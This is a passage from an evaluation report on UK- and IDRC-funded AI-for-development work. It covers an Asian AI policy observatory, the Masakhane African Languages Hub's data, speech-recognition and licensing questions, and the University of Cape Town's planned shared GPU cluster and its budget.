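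The FCDO reports that in 2024/25 AI4D's grantees contributed to drafting the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and the African Union's continental strategy. Grantees also helped put strategies into practice in Senegal, Benin and Ghana. This much involvement in one year is good evidence that governments want this kind of help. The head of the AI laboratory at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology worked on Ghana's national strategy.

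The African record is only a partial guide to Asia. The African hubs' results came after years of building relationships, starting in the first phase. The hubs also had the African Union, which could adopt one strategy for the continent. Asia has no equivalent. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) covers about half of the Observatory's territory, and no regional body of similar weight covers South Asia. In its three years, the Asian network will have to deal with many more governments individually.

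### Did the research change the policy?

In the same passage of its review, the FCDO says that grantees "were consulted" on AI policies and that they contributed to drafting them. Being consulted is different from contributing to a draft, because a government can consult a researcher and ignore the advice. DigiconAsia reports on a study of how governments consulted the public on AI policy, which found that most of the governments studied did not necessarily change anything in response to the comments. A grantee's presence during the drafting is therefore weak evidence of influence.

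The FCDO also counts 11 policies "informed" by AI4D evidence, and that count has the same weakness. If a researcher recommends that AI systems be fair and transparent, and the national strategy then includes a section on fairness and transparency, the researcher may have persuaded the ministry, or the ministry may already have held this view and invited a researcher who shared it. Quite possibly both took the idea from the same international guidelines, since nearly every AI strategy contains those words.

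A better test begins before the drafting, when the researcher writes down and dates a recommendation specific enough that the government would be unlikely to adopt it by chance, such as "Public hospitals must test diagnostic tools on local patients before using them." An evaluator then compares successive drafts to see when the provision appeared, and asks officials where it came from, preferably without the researcher in the room. The evaluator should also check whether a company, a donor or another ministry was asking for the same thing. This method, called process tracing, can rule out many false claims of influence, though it can't prove what would have happened without the research.

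AI4D plans to use a related method called outcome harvesting, in which evaluators collect changes that have already happened and work backwards to find what the programme contributed. This suits policy work, where influence often appears in unexpected places. But because the method starts from changes, it tends to miss advice that had no effect, so it may not show whether ten successes came from 12 recommendations or 300.

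Full evaluations in every country would be too expensive to expect from a project of this size, but the Observatory could keep a public register of every recommendation it makes, with the date, the recipient and what happened next. The register would cost almost nothing and be far more convincing than a count of meetings.

The FCDO lists as a programme assumption that policies informed by local evidence will lead to more responsible and inclusive AI. That may not happen even if the research is shown to have influenced policy, because a strategy can contain excellent provisions that no ministry has the staff to carry out.

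### What the Observatory could do in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka should be one of the easiest places for the Observatory to have an effect, because LIRNEasia has worked there for over 20 years. The government is also taking a public position on how the world should govern AI. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, LIRNEasia published an analysis of how closely the deputy minister of digital economy's position matched that of Chinese President Xi Jinping.

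Suppose the ministry now drafted a rule that public bodies must assess an AI system before buying it. The Observatory's map of skills would show whether Sri Lanka has enough people to carry out the assessments. If it has only a few dozen, the rule should probably begin with systems that decide on benefits or medical care, and leave office software for later. The case studies could show what similar checks cost elsewhere in the region, and the evaluation framework due in the first year could supply a first draft of the questions, which should include whether a system works in Sinhala and Tamil. The Observatory could also involve disabled people's organisations while the draft rule is still easy to change.

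The ministry would be free to ignore all of it. The Observatory can't compel a public body to reveal which AI systems it uses, so its map would miss the systems that agencies wanted to hide. A change of minister could suddenly end the work. Even if the rule passed, someone else would have to enforce it.

Elsewhere the Observatory will have fewer contacts and less idea of what a government wants. Singapore and Indonesia, for example, have called for a pragmatic approach to AI sovereignty, the question of who owns the models, chips and infrastructure a country relies on (Marketing-Interactive, *Singapore and Indonesia call for a pragmatic approach to AI sovereignty*). Singapore has plenty of expertise and is too rich to be a target for aid. In a one-party state such as Laos or Vietnam, a network that includes a digital rights group may struggle to get a meeting with the government. If it drops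 the subject of rights to get one, it gives up part of what AI4D means by responsible AI.

With about CAD 1 million a year, the Observatory can't do serious policy work in every country from Pakistan to the Philippines. It would do better to choose three or four governments that have a draft AI policy and an official who wants help, and to limit itself to maps and published comparisons elsewhere. LIRNEasia could do this within its plan, which commits it to policy work "across countries" without giving a number.

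## The Masakhane African Languages Hub: making AI work in 40 languages

The Languages Hub pays universities, companies and non-profits to record African languages and to build AI models and tools from the recordings. AI systems learn a language from examples, and most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages have very few in digital form. The UK's target of 40 languages therefore depends mainly on people producing new data. This takes a long time, and meanwhile the big AI companies' general models are improving quickly.

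### Why AI does worse in most African languages

Language models learn from very large amounts of text, mostly from the public web. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Only 0.057% of those pages are in an African language, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (October 2026), a post by Data Science for Social Impact, a laboratory at the University of Pretoria. The archive recognises just 28 African languages.

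Some of the missing text is in the archive under the wrong label. Software guesses the language of each page and developers use those guesses to select pages, so a Hausa page labelled as Arabic never reaches a Hausa model. The Pretoria team helped build a test of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and dialects, labelled by people who speak them. On a 100-point scale, the biggest general-purpose AI models scored about 24 points lower than software built only to recognise languages.

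Better labels are an easy improvement, and so is giving the archive more web addresses to crawl. The team asked 85 contributors in 19 countries for useful addresses and got 700, in 34 languages. Common Crawl's late-2025 collection then gained 343,000 African-language pages, and the number of Setswana pages rose by 279%. But the amount of text available is limited. The team ran 892,000 promising pages through two language detectors and kept the 109,062 on which both agreed.

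The team added the best existing collections, bringing the total to 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. General models train on trillions of them, so the whole African collection is less than 1% of what one needs. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of the collection, while 173 languages have under a million tokens each.

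Tokenization also makes African languages more expensive to use. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, learns its vocabulary mostly from English and other common web languages, so it keeps many English words whole and breaks up words it has rarely seen. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared the same sentences in English and 19 African languages. The GPT-5 tokenizer used 1.22 tokens per word in English, 1.64 in Hausa, 2.26 in Yoruba and 8.97 in Amharic, which has its own script. Companies charge by the token, so an Amharic service can cost several times as much as an English one. The Amharic service also answers more slowly and can keep less of a conversation in memory.

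Somide's cost estimates are too high for some languages because they compare tokens per word. Zulu often expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so a Zulu message needs fewer words. The Amharic problem is real, but developers can largely fix it by using Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, which lowers the Amharic ratio to English from 7.36 to 2.47.

Developers also have few ways to measure how badly their models perform. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues) brings together tests for 64 African languages because large multilingual evaluations often included only a handful of them. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) describes three years of new speech models for Bambara, a major language of Mali, with no standard test. Most developers reported scores on their own recordings, so it is impossible to tell whose model is better.

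### What the newest models can do

AI models can now do almost as well on exam questions in Swahili and Yoruba as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for the company's current models on Global-MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 42 languages. Claude Fable 5.2's score in Swahili is 99.2% of its English score, and its score in Yoruba is 98.5%. The best figures Anthropic gave in 2025 were 89.5% and 78.9%, on a different version of the test. Cheaper models are further behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 87.0% in Yoruba. This matters to a charity that can't afford the best model for every caller.

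Swahili and Yoruba are the only sub-Saharan languages in Anthropic's table, and both have far more text than most of the others. A model can also understand a language better than it writes it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) has results for older models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. Gemini sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili or Zulu as in English, but translating into African languages was much harder. Newer models have probably improved at translation too.

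A model that works in a language may still get facts wrong about the country where people speak it. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about national statistics, such as the fertility rate, for Nigeria, the UK and the US, asking every question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and about 50% on each of the other two countries. Asking in Yoruba lowered the Nigeria average by 9 points. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which are slightly behind the newest models, both got 28% on Nigeria in English.

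The models did no better when they could answer a Yoruba or Hausa question in English, so most of them didn't have the facts. The test is narrower than it looks, because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report. A model with web search could look up many of the Nigerian answers. Even so, a health or farming tool for Nigeria will need local information as well as fluent Hausa.

### From a spoken language to a working tool

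The Hub wants to reach rural people, older people and those who mainly speak their mother tongue, so much of its work is on speech. Makerere University in Uganda, for example, has an award to build a collection of speech about maternal and child health in five languages, including Acholi. A project like this begins by choosing the language and the use together, because what to record depends on the use. A phone line for pregnant women needs recordings of people talking about bleeding and dosages over a poor connection, and recordings of someone reading the news would be of little help.

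The team then recruits speakers of different ages and from different districts, and makes sure enough of them are women. Chair, the Hub's director, told the New Delhi panel that the Shona she speaks in Harare differs from the Shona spoken elsewhere. In *Linguistic Diversity*, an interview for the AI Now Institute (Chair, 2026), she adds that patriarchal norms can keep women out of such projects. Collectors may first have to persuade a chief or village headman.

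Each speaker should know who will keep the recording, what they may do with it and whether the speaker can withdraw. Chair warns that some countries have weak data protection laws and that people there may not know what their data is for. The community's agreement matters too, though Chair doesn't claim to know who owns a language. She has seen young people want to digitise their language to feel closer to their families, while their elders said "absolutely not". She says that if people aren't interested, the project has to accept that it won't happen.

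After the recording, transcribers type what they hear. They have to agree on spelling, which has never been standardised in many languages, and on what to do when a speaker switches to English mid-sentence. CLEAR Global, a language non-profit, recommends keeping the mixed sentences because many Africans talk that way. Other people then check the transcripts against the audio.

A team building a speech model almost always starts with a general model that has already learned from many languages, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the new recordings. Some models are much better starting points than others. *WaxalNet* (2026) compares five fine-tuned models in 19 African languages, and in Acholi the share of wrong characters ranges from 13.7% for the best model to 35.0% for the worst.

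The team tests the model on speakers who are not in its training data, then releases the data and the model with a description and a licence. Someone has to keep them online and correct mistakes after the grant ends. The Hub has worked with the Lacuna Fund, an earlier funder of datasets, to locate the Fund's collections and keep them accessible.

### What an error rate means

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which compares the computer's transcript with a correct one, the reference:

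word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose a nurse says "Give the child two tablets after every meal" and a model transcribes this as "Give to the child ten tablets after meal". It has inserted "to", substituted "ten" for "two" and deleted "every". That is three errors in eight words, an error rate of 37.5%. All three errors count equally, although only the change from "two" to "ten" could poison the child. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a model can insert any number of extra words.

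Word error rate is especially harsh on tonal languages, where pitch changes the meaning of a word. In Yoruba the same letters can mean "husband", "hoe" or "vehicle", depending on the tones. If a model gets every letter right but one tone wrong, the whole word counts as an error. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a word error rate of 78.8% for Yoruba from a model that got only 30.5% of characters wrong. When scored on the individual features of each sound, the model had an error rate of 15.1%. It was closer to being useful than its word error rate suggests, though a wrong tone can still change what a patient seems to have said.

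The best test of current speech models, *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), covers 39 African languages, almost as many as the 40 the UK has promised. It tested 52 openly available models on 199,438 recordings. The most accurate model, from Meta's Omnilingual ASR family, typically got about one word in three wrong. OpenAI's Whisper large v3, which many projects use as a starting point, had a median word error rate of 98%. The smallest and fastest Omnilingual model was about 85 times as fast as the most accurate one, but got more than half the words wrong.

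### How many hours of speech are enough?

A funder with a fixed budget has to decide whether to collect 400 hours of speech in one language or 200 in each of two. CLEAR Global studied this question in a project funded by the Gates Foundation, which ran from September 2024 to March 2026. Its partners trained the same models on different amounts of speech and measured how the word error rate fell.

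Sunbird AI and Badr Abdullah of Saarland University trained models on the same collection of about 263,000 Kinyarwanda recordings. The audio was mostly clear, and each recording had one person speaking naturally for 20 to 30 seconds about a subject such as health or farming. Sunbird AI trained Whisper large v3 after removing 7,000 recordings with wrong labels and adding noise to imitate real conditions. Abdullah trained a smaller model, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, and also worked on other languages.

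| Language | Model | Hours | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper large v3 | 100 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper large v3 | 200 | 9.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | 250 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | 500 | 9.6% |
| Swahili | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | 200 | 9.7% |
| Swahili | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | 400 | 8.8% |
| Zulu | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | 250 | 16.3% |
| Kikuyu | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | about 140 | 25.2% |
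| Fulani | MMS | 120 | 40% |

CLEAR Global fitted a curve to all its results and estimated that doubling the hours of data cuts the error rate by 19.2%. At that rate, halving the errors takes about nine and a half times as much data. The organisation calls the curve illustrative, and it looks too optimistic for well-supplied languages, because the doublings in the table cut errors by only 10% to 12%. So the funder should usually choose 200 hours in each of two languages, unless the use requires very high accuracy.

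Bad data can waste most of the effort. The Kikuyu collection had recordings with no transcript, the same letter stored in two ways, and unexplained tags in the text. Even with about 140 hours of it, the model got a quarter of the words wrong. The Fulani recordings were noisy, and the model did worse on them. Zulu had better recordings but still lagged behind Swahili, probably because its sound system is harder for the models. A target of 200 hours per language is therefore only a rough guide.

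Artificial speech does not yet solve this problem. When CLEAR Global added computer-generated voices to the training data, its models for Dholuo and Chichewa improved by around 6%, too little to make them practical. Some of the language models used to write the scripts produced Hausa when prompted for Kanuri, a largely unrelated language from the same part of Africa.

The Kinyarwanda results are encouraging for the Hub, because a couple of hundred hours of good recordings were enough to train a general model to get nine words in ten right. But those results came from clear recordings of one person at a time. On more spontaneous speech in African languages, the lowest average error rate in *AfriVox-v2* (2026) is 23.78%.

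### The Hub and its calls for proposals

Masakhane means "to build together". It began in 2019 as a community of researchers who wanted their own languages in digital form but couldn't find anyone to pay for the work. They started with translated religious texts, which were among the few sources available in many African languages. Tajuddeen Gwadabe, now on the Hub's staff, told Cheney that Masakhane takes a participatory approach that values the people who label the data and check translations as much as those who build the models.

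The Hub grew out of this community, and the Masakhane Research Foundation runs it. The donors' joint £8 million investment made it a funder as well as a research group. The Hub says it works on data, research, practical uses and strengthening African institutions, and aims to "empower" one billion Africans by 2029. It is also preparing its own tests of AI on speech and text, because the Chair thinks existing ones miss African conditions. Another project, Echo, will develop uses to improve women's health and incomes.

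The January 2026 call included 50 languages, but its speech recognition part covered only 18, according to ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa's digital language gap*. The call asked for a balance of women's and men's voices. HapaKenya reported the call on 12 January, and applications closed on 25 January. A team that first heard about it in the news therefore had less than two weeks to apply, which favours groups that already have partners and a plan.

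LINGUA Africa, which Chair announced in New Delhi, offered more time and more money. According to iAfrica, each project could get up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, though some received only the credits. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa. The Hub announced the 26 winners, about 3% of applications, in August at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos. Their cash awards total at most $6.5 million.

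Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 winners and gives an African country for 21 of them. The others are in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates. One project will record Tjwao and Doma, two very small languages of southern Africa, while a World Health Organization project covers ten languages, most of them large. Arusha Technical College is building a collection of Tanzanian Sign Language, and the Women Lawyers Association of Malawi wants to use AI in Chichewa to improve women's access to justice.

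### Which work the UK pays for

The Hub's donors don't all pay for the same things.

| Work | Named funders | The UK's part |
|---|---|---|
| The Hub | FCDO, IDRC, Gates Foundation | A share of the £8 million |
| January 2026 call | FCDO, IDRC, Gates Foundation, Google.org | Not published separately |
| LINGUA Africa | Gates Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft | Not named as a funder |

In New Delhi, Chair also mentioned the AI4D partners as part of LINGUA Africa, but the Hub's award notice does not list them. The UK probably supports the scheme indirectly, because it partly funds the organisation that leads it. The UK could fairly claim a share of the results of the January call, but it would be misleading to count all 26 LINGUA Africa projects and their 50 or more languages among its results.

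AI4D had produced little in this field before the Hub started work. The FCDO counted six new datasets across the programme in the year to March 2025, one of which was about language. It contained recordings of people in Ghana reading English scripts, for research on accents.

### Forty languages and 700 million people

The UK's figure of 700 million people dates from 2023, when the target was 46 languages. According to ANI's *UK pledges 80 million pounds for AI projects globally, including in Africa* (2023), the British High Commission in India gave it as the number of people who speak those languages. The UK later cut the target to 40 languages but kept the same figure, possibly because the six dropped languages had few speakers or because Africa's population had grown.

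So the 700 million are speakers, nearly half of Africa's population. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Hub's own. *From Data to Impact*, by Gwadabe and Taban, counts nearly one billion speakers of roughly 50 major languages. The UK's 40 languages average 17.5 million speakers each. If both lists started with the largest languages and counted speakers the same way, the ten extra languages would each have fewer than 17.5 million speakers, but they would need about 30 million each to bring the total to a billion. The two figures must come from different lists or different ways of counting.

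Microsoft's figure for LINGUA Africa is different again, at more than 500 million speakers. Adding these totals together would count some speakers more than once, because Chichewa (also called Nyanja) and Swahili each appear in five of the 26 projects.

Second languages are a likely source of confusion. In a Kenyan village of 100 people, 60 might have grown up speaking Kikuyu and 40 speaking Kamba, while 80 of them also speak Swahili. Adding up the speakers of each language would give 180. Counting only first languages would give 100, but would leave out Swahili. The best method for the UK's claim is to count each person once if they speak any of the 40 languages well enough to use a tool in it. The UK hasn't said whether it did this.

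Even a perfect count of speakers would show only how many people might benefit. Suppose the Malawian lawyers build a good legal assistant in Chichewa. It can help a woman only if she has a legal problem, knows the tool exists, can get to a phone and trusts the answer enough to act on it. She gains less if, like many people, she could already use an AI system in English. Millions of people speak Chichewa, but the tool might help only thousands of them, which would still be a good result for one grant.

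Without a standard for success, a language could count towards the 40 because a dataset exists, because a model gets two words in three right, or because people use a service in it every day. The UK government's entry for the Hub in its February release doesn't list the languages. The UK and IDRC could solve much of this by publishing a table that lists the 40 languages and gives, for each, the hours of checked speech, the score on an open test and the number of people using tools built from the data.

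### Do open licences help the wrong people?

The Hub requires the projects it funds to share their data and models under open licences such as CC-BY, according to a grant listing on fundsforNGOs. CC-BY lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they give credit. The largest technology companies can therefore use recordings shared this way to improve their products, and can sell those products to the people who made the recordings.

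Chair, whose own organisation makes these grants, takes the worry seriously. A few years ago, she says, people laughed at African researchers who talked about AI in their languages, but now companies see a market. Her advice is to "follow the money", and she asks whether the people who provide the data will also build the technology. She also fears that states and companies will find surveillance easier once machines understand what people are saying.

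Supporters of open licences can reply that closing the data would hurt start-ups more than large companies. Google can afford to collect its own recordings, and it has worked with the University of Ghana to record people whose speech differs from the standard. A start-up in Kampala can't afford this, so free data is worth far more to it. Large companies also sometimes share what they learn from open data. Muchai and colleagues, who work for Microsoft in Nairobi, relied on public collections, including recordings from volunteers, to test 52 models, and anyone can now use the results to choose one.

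But a CC-BY licence requires a company to give only credit in return, which is worth little once a recording is mixed into a model's training data. The licence is also permanent, so a community that changes its mind can't recall the copies. It is awkward that Google.org and Microsoft help fund data that Google and Microsoft may then use for free. The arrangement is legal and the companies have been open about it, but they could recover some of the value of their donations this way.

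A licence could instead make the data free for African users and charge large companies. This seems fairer, but it would be hard to enforce because it is very difficult to prove that a company trained a model on a particular recording. Legal conditions could also deter the small users the licence is meant to help.

Open licences are probably right for most of what the Hub funds, such as speakers describing their symptoms or asking about crops, as long as the speakers really agreed. They are a poor fit for family stories or religious speech that a community wants some control over. The open-licence rule listed on fundsforNGOs applies to every dataset, so a community that would share its language on certain conditions must either release it under an open licence or go without the Hub's money.

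### Will general models do the job anyway?

Claude has made progress in Yoruba. If general models become this good without the Hub's help, small language projects could be out of date before they finish.

Some small projects already look weak next to the general models. Afolabi and colleagues tested two models adapted to African languages, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, which scored 15% and 11% on the Nigerian questions in English, against 28% for GPT-5.6. Both are tiny compared with GPT-5.6, so the gap isn't surprising. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), models with extra training in African languages were worse at teaching those languages to English speakers than the models they started from. The adapted models had trained on text very different from the task, which may explain the result.

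But general models have weaknesses too. Their progress is easiest to see in languages with good tests, which Tjwao lacks. The strongest models are also expensive and run on the developer's computers, so a hospital that must keep recordings of patients' voices on its own machines needs an open model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *AfriqueLLM* that open models trail commercial ones most in African languages. Speech is further behind than text. In *AfriVox-v2*, Sahara-v2, a model specialised for African speech, had a lower error rate than all the others, including general models such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, though this may partly reflect which recordings each model had already been trained on.

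General models and local projects also depend on each other, so the choice between them is partly a false one. All five models in *WaxalNet* were general models that developers fine-tuned on African speech. The best got 9.8% of characters wrong on average. Error rates ranged from 2.8% in Luganda to more than 20% in Ikposo, a small language of Togo and Ghana. Whisper wasn't useful in Kinyarwanda until developers trained it on recordings of the language. When a better general model comes out, a developer can train it on the same recordings within weeks, but collecting 200 hours of speech takes longer.

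The Hub's safest investments are therefore recordings, transcripts and tests, which keep their value whichever company has the best model. Its grants for new models are the riskiest. Before paying for one, the Hub should ask the team to compare its plan with the best general model available that month, both before and after fine-tuning on local data. For Swahili or Yoruba text, the general model will often perform better, and the Hub would do more good by spending the money on a language nobody has recorded yet.

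## The Cape Town compute hub: building and sharing a cluster

A team that has recorded 200 hours of speech still needs GPUs to train a model on the recordings. Under the African Compute Initiative (ACI), the University of Cape Town plans to buy a cluster, a group of servers joined by a fast network, and share it with universities across Africa. The ACI has about CAD 8.4 million over three years. As of early December 2026, the university does not appear to have announced an order for the hardware.

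### How short of GPUs is Africa?

The best-known figure is that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which looked at 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, a network that Lee founded. About 1% had GPUs in their own offices, and another 4% could pay for GPUs online, mostly up to about $1,000 a month. The rest used Google Colab, a free service with usage limits, or laptops without GPUs.

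Researchers still rely on this figure, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cited it in November. But the figure is two years old and describes only one network. Tsado also has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded a company that rents out GPUs.

In *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026) found about 256 data centres listed in Africa, 64 of them in South Africa, compared with 540 in the UK. GPUs are even scarcer outside a few cities. Google has no African location for its own AI chips, and Amazon keeps its largest GPU fleets outside Africa, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026).

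South Africa's position changed quickly in 2026. In September a group of companies launched a cloud with more than 400 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. *SA gets a 400-GPU AI cloud* (Goldstuck, 2026) reported that local firms could already rent capacity, but *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (tech.africa) noted that the partners' statement gave no start date for the service. In October Cassava's commercial supercomputer in Cape Town was serving customers and ranked 36th in the world, according to *Cassava supercomputer ranked 36th on TOP500 list* (DailyNews, 2026).

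These machines may be enough to meet the demand that researchers have measured so far. *Africa's AI moment* (Tsado and Miller, 2025) puts Africa's unmet need for model training at 7 million GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) over three years. About 270 GPUs running day and night would meet that need, and the cloud has 400. If the estimate is right, African researchers are now short of money more than machines. The same paper reports that many data centres have under-used racks. In Kenya, a single GPU costs about 75% of the average annual income per person, according to GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*.

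The estimate could also be much too low, because people don't ask for computing power they don't expect to get. After the project's May 2026 workshop, Mozilla reported that African researchers were not attempting some projects because they assumed they couldn't get the computing power. Its examples include malaria drug discovery, sign-language translation and the transcription of court hearings in people's mother tongues.

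The University of Cape Town says demand for its existing research cluster increasingly exceeds capacity. When the university last renewed the cluster, the new equipment included 21 ordinary servers and a single machine with four GPUs.

### Should a university own its GPUs or rent them?

Tsado and Lee argue for owning hardware, mainly by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. The money could buy enough cloud credits, which are prepaid time on a company's computers, to give ten start-ups an A100 (an older Nvidia GPU) each for five hours a day over two years. Alternatively, it could buy hardware to serve 15 start-ups for ten hours a day over five years. Owning would provide about 270,000 GPU-hours, compared with 36,500 from cloud credits, so each hour appears to cost less than a seventh as much.

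I don't think this comparison is sound. In it, each start-up pays $5,000 a month for about 150 hours, or $33 an hour. Elsewhere in the same article, $1,000 buys about 60 hours, or $17 an hour. Cloud companies often rent A100s in servers of eight, and $33 is a more plausible price for the whole server than for one GPU. If $33 pays for all eight GPUs, $1 million would rent about 240,000 GPU-hours, and owning the cluster would lose most of its advantage.

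Whether owning GPUs is cheaper than renting them depends on how busy they are. An owned GPU costs nearly the same whether or not anyone uses it, so a cluster that is idle half the time costs about twice as much per useful hour as one that is always busy. A renter pays only for the hours booked. Owning therefore suits a university with a steady queue of work, as Cape Town has, while a laboratory that trains a model twice a year is better off renting.

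Owners also have more control over whose work comes first and where the data stays. Tsado and Lee say that Africans with cloud credits rarely get the newer GPUs and often wait until users elsewhere have finished. Renting from a local company can solve some of these problems. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026) describes a Nigerian language project that faced waits of several weeks, prices in dollars and doubts about storing data abroad. The project instead rented GPUs in Nigeria from Tsado's company for about 30% less.

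Somebody has to install and repair an owned cluster, which adds cost but also teaches skills that cloud credits do not. The owner also bears the depreciation. At the May workshop, Rob Simmonds, who helps run the university's ilifu research cloud, said a cluster loses most value in its first 18 months. He therefore thought getting it running quickly and reliably mattered much more than maximum performance, Thwani reports.

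Old machines also become a security problem. In late May 2026, intruders broke into parts of Lengau, South Africa's ten-year-old national supercomputer, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the science minister blamed weaknesses in the ageing system, some of whose components were no longer fully supported by their makers. A cloud company would normally replace such equipment itself. The University of Cape Town says it will include the ACI in its regular computer renewal cycle and may charge companies to use it, but it has not said how much money this would provide.

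IDRC plans to offer both cloud access and an owned cluster. Researchers could start on rented machines while the university builds the cluster, and rent again for occasional jobs too big for it. Some countries' laws also restrict sending data abroad, so a hospital there might not be able to send patient records to Cape Town, but it could rent a server in its own country. Mozilla says the workshop found a single Cape Town hub "structurally insufficient" for this reason and pointed the ACI towards a distributed model.

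### What the university plans to build

The cluster will go into a refurbished data centre on the university's campus. It will have GPU servers, fast networking and several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of storage. The university intends it for training, adapting and running AI models, and for large simulations. ITWeb's *UCT to host continent's largest university AI cluster* (2026) lists climate, epidemics, African languages and astronomy among the likely subjects.

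Two open-source programs will manage the cluster. OpenStack divides the servers into virtual machines that work like separate computers, so one researcher can have a single GPU while another has eight, with different software. Ceph spreads data across many disks, with enough redundancy to recover the data if one fails. Ilifu already uses both programs and has over 600 active users, mostly in astronomy and bioinformatics. This probably reduces the technical risk, as the university says. But training one model across several servers needs very fast links between GPUs, and experience with astronomy software won't help much if those links are slow.

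Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to work mostly offline. A researcher in Malawi, for example, would write the instructions for a job on a laptop and send them when the connection worked. The job would wait in a queue until enough GPUs were free, run without the researcher needing to stay online, and save its results to download later.

The data still has to get to Cape Town. Agbeyangi and Lukose put Africa's median broadband speed in 2022 at 8.2 megabits per second. At that speed, sending two hundred hours of uncompressed speech, or about 23 gigabytes, would take just over six hours. Ten terabytes of climate data would take almost four months, so posting a hard disk would be quicker. The planned storage could help by keeping popular datasets next to the GPUs.

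Users will log in with their home university password. Cape Town will rely on the home university to confirm who they are, so its staff won't have to check each new student by hand. When a student leaves and the home account closes, access to the cluster should end too. However, a password stolen at any partner could let an intruder in, which is a greater concern after the Lengau break-in.

People who have never used a cluster will need training as well as access. *What effective AI capability investment looks like*, by someone who has taught machine learning in Malawi and Nigeria, argues that donors wrongly treat hardware as the only barrier. Participants at the May workshop agreed that training and technical support mattered as much as hardware. The ACI plans training workshops, aimed especially at early-career and underrepresented researchers. But if it reached 300 users, its four new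 technical staff would each have 75 to support while also keeping the cluster running.

### Targets and progress

In March 2026 the university set three targets:

- a working cluster within 12 months, so by March 2027
- around 100 active users in the first year
- 300 active users across at least five institutions by the end of the third year

The user targets are modest, since ilifu already has twice as many users. They are also vague, because the university has not said what counts as an "active" user or whether the third year is counted from the start of the cluster or of the project. Cape Town could count as one of the five institutions, so 296 users there and one at each of four others would meet the target while doing little for the rest of Africa. A minimum share of GPU time for outside users would be a much better target.

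Thirty-five people attended the May workshop. According to Thwani's late-June account, the next phase still included refining the technical architecture and assessing demand. In August, Mozilla surveyed computing needs at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos.

That leaves less than four months to meet the first target, and GPU servers often take a long time to arrive. The university could still meet it, because the building is ready and the staff know the software. Missing it by a few months would not matter much if the university used the time to choose a better design. GPUs lose value after purchase, so it is cheaper to debate the design before ordering than after delivery.

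Splitting a small cluster among four countries would keep more data within national borders, but each site would have too few GPUs for a large job and would need its own technicians. I think a better use of this budget would be one main cluster in Cape Town, with rented capacity in countries whose laws require data to stay there.

### How many GPUs could the budget buy?

The project has about US$6 million, at CAD 1.40 to the US dollar. Neither IDRC nor the university has published a hardware budget, so the following split is a guess. It assumes the grant pays for the solar panels.

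| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and networking | A fifth of the budget | $1.2m |
| Technical staff | Four people for three years at $60,000 a year | $0.7m |
| Electricity, repairs and support | $200,000 a year for three years | $0.6m |
| Solar panels, training, cloud credits and management | A lump sum | $1.1m |
| GPU servers | What remains | $2.4m |

GSMA says that Nvidia's most powerful chips have sold for as much as $40,000 each. At that price, a server with eight of them would cost $400,000, with $320,000 for the GPUs and $80,000 for the rest. The budget would buy six servers, or 48 GPUs. If only $1.2 million were left for servers, it would buy 24 GPUs, and $3.6 million would buy 72. The same money would buy more of a cheaper GPU, but each would be slower at training.

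Forty-eight GPUs running all year provide 420,480 GPU-hours. If repairs and gaps between jobs take up 30% of that time, researchers would use about 294,000 hours. Shared equally among 300 users, that is 980 hours each a year, or about 19 a week. Tsado and Lee's paying cloud users could afford about 14 hours a week on an older GPU. The average ACI user would get only slightly more time, but on a faster machine and perhaps free of charge. The gain would be much larger for the 95% with no paid access.

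The full $6 million would come to about $4 per GPU-hour if the cluster ran for five years, excluding running costs for the last two, or about $10 if it stopped after two years. If the servers lost half their value in 18 months, each month they sat in boxes after delivery would waste about $67,000, more than a technician's assumed annual salary.

### How far will the solar panels go?

The university plans to install about 180 kilowatts of solar panels on its upper campus. It expects them to generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year and to avoid about 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

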